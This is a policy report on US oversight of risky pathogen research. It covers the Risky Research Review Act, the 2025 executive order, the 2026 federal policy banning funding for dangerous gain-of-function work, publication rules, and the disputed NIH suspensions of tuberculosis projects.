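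High-consequence pathogens include any pathogen likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause moderate to severe disease. The bill also lists specific viruses and bacteria, including Ebola, smallpox, plague, most influenza A viruses other than seasonal flu, and the whole group of coronaviruses to which SARS, the COVID-19 virus and WIV1 belong. The 2017 Wuhan experiment would probably have needed the Board's approval under this definition. NIH could not have exempted it by arguing that WIV1 had never infected a person. The Board would have the final say in any dispute over the definitions.

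Every applicant for federal life-science funding would have to state, under penalty of perjury, whether the proposed work is high-risk. The funding agency would then certify the answer, yes or no, and notify the Board at least 30 days before making an award. If a project became high-risk partway through, the researchers would have to pause it within 24 hours and report the change within five days.

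The president would appoint the Board's nine members: an executive director who must be a life scientist, five other life scientists, two national security experts and one biosafety expert. No one who had been a federal employee in the previous three years could serve. Taking part in high-risk research would count as a potential conflict of interest, which could lead to a member's recusal or removal.

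The Board would have 120 days to decide by majority vote, weighing the expected benefits against the risks and asking whether a safer method could achieve the same result. It could refuse federal funding, set minimum safety and security measures, and suspend funding for work already under way. It could also choose to review any other life-science proposal, even one that the applicant and the agency considered low-risk. In an emergency, an agency could fund the work temporarily if the Board had not decided within 15 days. The Board could not stop an experiment that a company, foundation or foreign government paid for.

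Institutions that knowingly made a false statement, or failed to report a change, would face proceedings to exclude them from federal funding. Agency staff who knowingly broke the certification rules would face disciplinary action and permanently lose any relevant security clearance.

### The bill's progress and the case for it

Paul introduced the first version, S. 4667, on 10 July 2024. It seems to have had no predecessor in 2023, since the legislative tracker in the American Institute of Physics's *Risky Research Review Act* lists nothing earlier. Paul and Peters then negotiated a revision, which the committee approved 8–1 on 25 September, according to AAMC's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research Review Act*. The full Senate never voted on it.

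The two senators reintroduced the bill as S. 854 on 5 March 2025, and Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, introduced a House version the same day. The committee approved S. 854 by 11–2 that July, with two Democrats voting against it. PolicySoup's *Risky Research Review Act* lists the bill's placement on the Senate calendar in September 2025 as the most recent step. There is no sign of a floor vote in either chamber, and the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

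Peters's support makes the bill an exception to the partisan split at the hearings. He opposed Paul's treatment of Fauci but agreed that high-risk research needed an independent overseer. Paul told the committee in July 2025 that a permanent board judging individual projects would be better than an outright ban, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee* (2025). He also argued that a law would last longer than a presidential order like the one Trump had signed that May. Some of his colleagues wanted to go much further, with a February 2025 Senate bill that would have denied federal research grants to any institution that conducted certain gain-of-function work.

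Supporters mainly argue that scientists and their funding agencies should not be the only judges of risks that fall on everyone. In the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Dr. Paul’s Bipartisan Risky Research Review Act to Oversee Gain-of-Function Research Advances*, Jay Bhattacharya, later director of NIH, welcomed the end of researchers' "carte blanche to regulate themselves". Ebright estimated that the bill's definitions would cover less than 0.1% of biomedical research.

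Robert Redfield, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, claimed there that such a law could have prevented the pandemic if it had existed ten years earlier. The case for independent review does not depend on this claim, which could be true only if the pandemic began with a laboratory accident in work that depended on US money. The Board could have refused the EcoHealth grant, but it would have had no power over what the Wuhan institute did with Chinese funding.

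### What critics objected to

Koblentz and two biosafety specialists criticised the original bill in the health publication STAT News, then assessed the September 2024 revision in *A Risky Review of Research* (Koblentz, Gillum and Moritz, 2024). They acknowledged that the revision addressed three of their concerns by giving a biosafety expert a seat on the Board, adding a faster procedure for emergencies and defining high-risk research more clearly. They also found its penalties less severe.

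They still objected mainly that the Board could intervene in any federally funded life-science research. This does not contradict Ebright's estimate, because the Board could call in any of these projects even if very few meet the definition of high-risk research. The Board could also widen that definition and add pathogens by majority vote, and the bill did not require it to consult the public on its review procedures.

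They also expected delays. The 30 days for agency notice and 120 days for the Board could hold up a high-risk project for five months. Agencies might also take longer to review harmless proposals, because staff would have to certify each claim that the work was not high-risk. Yet this second check addresses the failure that sponsors saw in the Wuhan grant, where NIH decided that its rules did not apply and nobody outside the department reviewed the decision. Koblentz himself had said in 2021 that NIH should document such reviews and explain its reasoning. Auditing a random sample of low-risk proposals might catch most mistakes with less delay.

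Koblentz and colleagues thought the conflict-of-interest rules could exclude the scientists who understood the work best. They also worried about political pressure, because congressional committees would have access to all of the Board's records and the Board could audit grants awarded years earlier. To them, these powers seemed designed for investigating the EcoHealth grant. Researchers might respond by avoiding dangerous pathogens, or by taking private or foreign money that came with little oversight. The 2025 bill kept all of these provisions.

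### Publication and the demand for disclosure

The Act would not restrict what scientists publish. Its closest provision would require the Board to consider a project's "information risks" alongside its physical ones. The Board could refuse to fund an experiment because the results would be dangerous to know, but it would have no power to edit, delay or suppress a paper. Simon Wain-Hobson, who supported the bill, complained in his statement to the committee that such work was "freely available on the web", but the bill would not remove existing papers.

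The Act would make more information public. It calls for an annual report on each decision about high-risk research, including the name and location of the institution involved, with a classified annex for sensitive details. However, the deadline for the first report runs from the day the Board sets up an advisory panel, and the Board doesn't have to set one up, so the deadline might never start.

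Members of Congress also asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine this research. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found broad agreement that the work could be dangerous, but no agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines and treatments. The health department told other federal bodies how many projects involved certain higher-risk pathogens and how it limited the dangers, but did not share this information more widely. GAO recommended that the department share key information about its risk reviews with researchers, Congress and the public, "as appropriate". The department neither agreed nor disagreed. By December 2025 it had not acted on a 2023 recommendation to disclose more about who reviewed the riskiest proposals and how they applied the criteria.

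In 2011 the worry was that scientists would reveal too much, but since the pandemic Congress has mostly complained that officials and laboratories reveal too little. A department can address both concerns by disclosing how many projects it approved, under what safety conditions and why, without describing how to alter a virus. This is harder when the reason for concern is itself a useful hint, as it was with the ferret experiments.

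Suspicion of the Wuhan institute also rests largely on what it did not publish. At the 2026 hearing, Paul accepted that none of its published viruses was close enough to have become the COVID-19 virus. He asked about more than 100 viruses that he said Shi had never published. If laboratories could lawfully keep more of their results secret, investigators would find it harder to confirm or rule out such suspicions.

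## The federal funding ban, publication rules and the chilling effect

While the Risky Research Review Act awaited a vote, President Trump restricted much of the same research by executive order. Executive Order 14292, signed on 5 May 2025, paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. It also gave the White House science office 120 days to write a lasting policy with the funding agencies, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*. The policy, dated 20 July 2026, was more than ten months late. The administration announced it on 28 July, the day before Fauci refused to answer the Senate's questions.

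NIH had started to act long before then. Two days after the order, it stopped accepting applications for DGOF research and withdrew its instructions for applying a 2024 oversight policy, according to NIH's *Implementation Update*. In June 2025 NIH said it would stop funding such work by foreign groups in "countries of concern" or in countries with inadequate oversight, suspend all other DGOF projects, and accept no requests for exceptions.

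Earlier rules, including the 2017 review system, mostly set out how officials should review a risky experiment before funding it. The new policy bans federal funding for some experiments outright. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), director Jay Bhattacharya called the policy the first "explicit prohibition" on dangerous gain-of-function research.

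The prohibition applies to federal money. Stopping all such research would take new legislation, according to a footnote in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Even so, a university that receives federal life-science funding must check all its life-science projects, whoever pays for them, against the policy's definitions. It must report any dangerous or potentially dangerous projects to its main federal funder each year. Boston University would probably have had to report its Omicron hybrid under this rule, although it paid for the experiment with its own money.

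The policy also bars federal funding for any life-science research in countries of concern, including China. The Wuhan grant would therefore be ineligible now, regardless of how anyone classified the experiments.

### The two-part test

An experiment counts as DGOF research if it meets both parts of a test. It must aim at, achieve or run a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" microbes from mirror images of natural molecules
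- disrupting immunity to the agent or the effect of a vaccine against it
- making it resistant to useful drugs or other protective measures, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent, such as the 1918 influenza virus

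The experiment must also be one that "could result in significant negative societal consequences", meaning substantial harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment.

If an experiment only has the potential to produce one of these outcomes, the policy treats it as potential DGOF research, which agencies may fund after a review. An outcome counts as potential if relevant experts would see a non-trivial likelihood of it, which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

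Fouchier's ferret experiments would almost certainly fall under the ban, because he set out to make a deadly flu virus spread between mammals. Much ordinary microbiology is harder to classify. The policy covers nearly any microbe that can harm a living thing, and a student who grows bacteria with an antibiotic to see which survive has produced drug resistance. Such an experiment avoids the ban only if its possible consequences are not serious enough, and the policy sets no probability or number of deaths as a threshold. One of its few examples of a serious consequence is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system.

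Reviewers must also weigh any contribution to drugs or vaccines against the possible harm. Two careful panels could classify the same experiment differently because they disagree about its benefits.

The vagueness results partly from fixing an old problem. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explained that earlier policies relied on a limited list of pathogens. The new policy is based on what an experiment could lead to. This makes exemptions like the one NIH gave the Wuhan hybrids harder to justify, but it also makes it harder for researchers to know in advance what the government will fund.

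Marc Lipsitch had cautiously supported the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. He was less sure about the finished policy. He said its possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive" in a *Science* article excerpted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Under the same wording, a lenient board could approve the experiments that worry him and a strict one could block harmless work.

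### From proposal to funding decision

A researcher who applies for federal money must first state in writing whether the project is dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) or potential DGOF research. If the project might be either, the researcher must write an initial analysis of risks and benefits with an institutional panel of at least five life-science experts. A designated official at the university certifies that the application is accurate and truthful.

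The funding agency then checks the researcher's answer and can overrule it. If the agency is considering the project, the researcher and the panel prepare a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that no DGOF research takes place. These go to a single government-wide review board, which should give its recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 in an emergency or for urgent national security work. Each year, the board can also audit up to a quarter of the projects that researchers declared safe.

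Bhattacharya wrote in The Wall Street Journal that funding agencies would no longer be able to grade their own work. That overstates the board's independence, because the funding agencies set it up and it makes a recommendation to "inform" their decisions. Under Rand Paul's bill, by contrast, an agency would need the approval of a separate body.

Researchers must keep checking for danger after they receive an award. If a project may have become DGOF research, they must stop work immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours.

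A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. The penalties can apply to someone who hides an unexpected DGOF result or fails to recognise one. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University, objected that scientists run experiments because they cannot always predict the results. Even a researcher who reports an unexpected result promptly can't be sure that an official will later agree about when it could first have been recognised.

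Agencies still have to turn much of this into working procedures. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave them 120 days to publish guidance, a deadline that passed on 17 November if counted from the policy's date. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still described the guidance as pending, and none appears to have been published since. Another passage of the policy allows 180 days, until mid-January 2027, so agencies could argue that they are not late. NIH will keep the suspended projects on hold until it has issued its requirements and the board exists.

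### What the policy requires about publication

The policy gives no official the power to stop a paper. Its passage on journals is advisory. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures for potential DGOF research, and editors "could consider" stricter scrutiny than ordinary peer review. Federally funded researchers must describe their precautions and the status of their institution's review only if a journal asks authors to identify such research in their cover letters.

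Funding conditions could have more force. The plan that goes to the review board may include telling publishers about a paper before submitting it, along with "other information sharing management". That phrase is broad enough to cover an agreement to leave a method out of a paper, although the policy never mentions redaction. Once an agency writes the plan into a grant, a researcher who ignores it risks the penalties. Requiring a researcher to omit a method would conflict with the spirit of the 1985 directive that leaves unclassified basic research unrestricted, and the policy does not list that directive among the documents it replaces.

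Institutions must also avoid releasing information that would compromise national security or the security of research. This rule appears in a passage about reporting privately funded projects, so it may be meant for details about laboratories rather than scientific results. The agencies' guidance could clarify what the rule covers.

The policy affects dangerous knowledge more directly before an experiment begins. Its definition of "significant negative societal consequences" includes an information hazard, so an agency could refuse to fund an experiment because of what others might do with the results, even if the laboratory is secure. Under the 2017 system, officials considered whether researchers would communicate responsibly, but now the danger of the knowledge itself can help put an experiment in a banned category.

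To fall under the policy, an experiment must still risk one of the seven outcomes. Showing that an unaltered bat virus could spread among people, which is Kevin Esvelt's main concern, produces none of them. The policy also exempts purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. Such a design consists entirely of information, so the exemption leaves out some of the research that most clearly fits the idea of an information hazard. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and artificial intelligence.

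Meanwhile, the government continues to promote openness. The policy stresses "the importance of sharing the knowledge, products, and results" of research. Since July 2025, NIH has also required researchers to send every accepted manuscript from work it funds to a free public archive, which releases it on the day of publication. By contrast, researchers have to withhold information only under certain conditions.

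Major journals had their own procedures long before the policy. In 2003 a group of editors, including those of *Science* and *Nature*, agreed that they might ask authors to modify a paper, or decline to publish it, if the potential harm outweighed the benefit. Nature's journals have also had life-science authors complete a form with a section on dual-use research of concern. These procedures rely on editors' judgement and cannot stop researchers from posting a preprint first.

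### The suspended projects

The term "chilling effect" is more useful when limited to permitted work that researchers or funders abandon because of controversy or fear. Critics often apply it to everything the new rules have stopped, including projects the government has formally suspended. Those suspensions are a direct effect of the rules and are much easier to count.

By late July 2025 NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis research, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), a New York organisation that campaigns for research on tuberculosis, HIV and hepatitis C. The *Science* article on the 2026 policy, published in Chinese by the news site 虎嗅网 as *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reported that NIH suspended 40 awards in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, and had since paused at least several more. Under the 2017 system, only a handful of projects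 had ever reached the health department's committee.

Tuberculosis was an unexpected target for rules that grew out of a pandemic. Scientists do not usually expect it to cause a dangerous outbreak, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. NIH flagged 12 of the 22 projects under the part of the order that covers drug resistance and evading detection. Treatment Action Group argued that most of the suspended tuberculosis studies used common techniques to find the genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, persist through treatment or escape the immune system, and that some aimed to weaken it. Other suspensions puzzled scientists even more, because the projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses and did not work directly with the viruses.

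Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, overrode experts and added to the list nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers had judged safe, according to a Washington Post report that the campaign group cited. NIH did not deny that staff had shortened the list. In a statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, it said that staff had "inappropriately made an assessment" of which projects were dangerous, when their task was to identify every project that might be.

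A broad suspension is defensible as a brief pause while experts sort the projects, but this one has lasted more than a year, although NIH called it temporary. The board that should review the projects was not due until October 2026. Memoli also sent the White House a list of 172 more awards for potential suspension, which exceeds the number of papers that Godbold and colleagues found appeared to describe dangerous work. Papers and grants are not directly comparable, but the difference suggests that NIH identified far more research than most definitions of dangerous work would cover.

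### Refusals by funders and self-censorship

NIH's best-known refusal to fund such research came before the executive order. Troy Sutton, a virologist at Pennsylvania State University, proposed to study an altered H7N9 virus in ferrets. H7N9 is a bird flu strain that emerged in 2013 and infected more than 1,500 people, nearly all in China, killing about 40% of those with confirmed infections. The proposal passed the federal review for the riskiest experiments, but NIH declined to fund it. Sutton told The New York Times in 2023 that health officials had mentioned the lab-leak controversy when they advised him to pursue different experiments.

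If his account is right, this is a clear example of a chilling effect, because experts had judged the work acceptable and no rule prevented NIH from paying for it. But it is one scientist's account of what officials told him. Passing a safety review does not entitle a project to funding, and NIH may have thought that safer experiments would answer much the same question.

NIH has since restricted some research that does not alter viruses. In October 2026 it revived a network for studying emerging diseases but barred it from searching for new viruses in wildlife, a restriction that researchers said conflicted with the programme's mission, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). This goes beyond the DGOF ban, because the policy's seven outcomes do not cover finding a natural virus. The restriction would please both people who suspect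 that a scientist caught the COVID-19 virus while sampling bats and people who, like Esvelt, worry about identifying dangerous viruses.

Self-censorship is the hardest part of the complaint to test because unwritten proposals leave no record. In the same 2023 report, nearly two dozen virologists described a retreat from sensitive experiments. Some spoke anonymously because they feared losing funding or career prospects. Some had stopped proposing such work because government reviews were slow and opaque, which suggests that fear of controversy was only part of the reason for the retreat.

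After the 2026 policy came out, Gronvall said it was "intended to put a chill" on infectious-disease research. She had been more hopeful about the 2024 policy, which she thought officials could apply without "a chilling effect on needed research", as Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in The New York Times. She therefore objects to these particular rules rather than oversight in general. Allen Segal, chief strategy officer of the American Society for Microbiology, feared that extensive reporting duties and harsh penalties would drive scientists away from valuable studies.

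Gronvall and Segal made a prediction and gave no counts of abandoned proposals, missing papers or researchers leaving the field. Even good counts would be hard to interpret. NIH has refused applications for DGOF research since May 2025, so a drop in proposals could mean that scientists were obeying the rules. NIH also cut or delayed many unrelated grants in the same period. A better test would track clearly permitted pathogen research and compare it with similar fields that face no such controversy. So far, the evidence of self-censorship is mostly individual accounts, which show that some scientists have changed their plans but not how many.

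### The value of the lost research

The harm from a chilling effect depends on how useful the abandoned research would have been. The American Society for Microbiology said that shutting down the categories of research in the new policy would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats", according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. In an earlier letter about the suspended grants, the society had argued that the research already went through a high level of review. Segal welcomed the attempt to hold other countries to American safety standards, but wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training at home instead of risking a ban on useful work.

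Critics reply that decades of such research have done little to prepare the world for a pandemic. NIH's leaders have applied a similar argument to all of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which Fauci used to run. Officials told its staff to remove references to "pandemic preparedness" and planned to review its grants in that area, according to Scientific American's *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'*. Supporters of the new direction wrote that the institute's work "clearly neither prevented the pandemic" nor spared Americans some of the highest excess mortality in the developed world.

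That is a weak test of the institute's research. Before 2020, scientists there helped work out how to stabilise coronavirus spike proteins, and several COVID-19 vaccines used the method. But this success does not answer Bahry's objection to the contested experiments, because the method did not depend on making a virus more dangerous.

The critics' argument applies best to proposals like Sutton's, whose main benefit would be warning of a pandemic that might never come. It hardly applies to the tuberculosis projects, because tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, drug-resistant strains already circulate, and doctors could use a better treatment immediately. The government has therefore suspended some research despite an unusually strong case for its benefits and a weaker case than usual for its danger.
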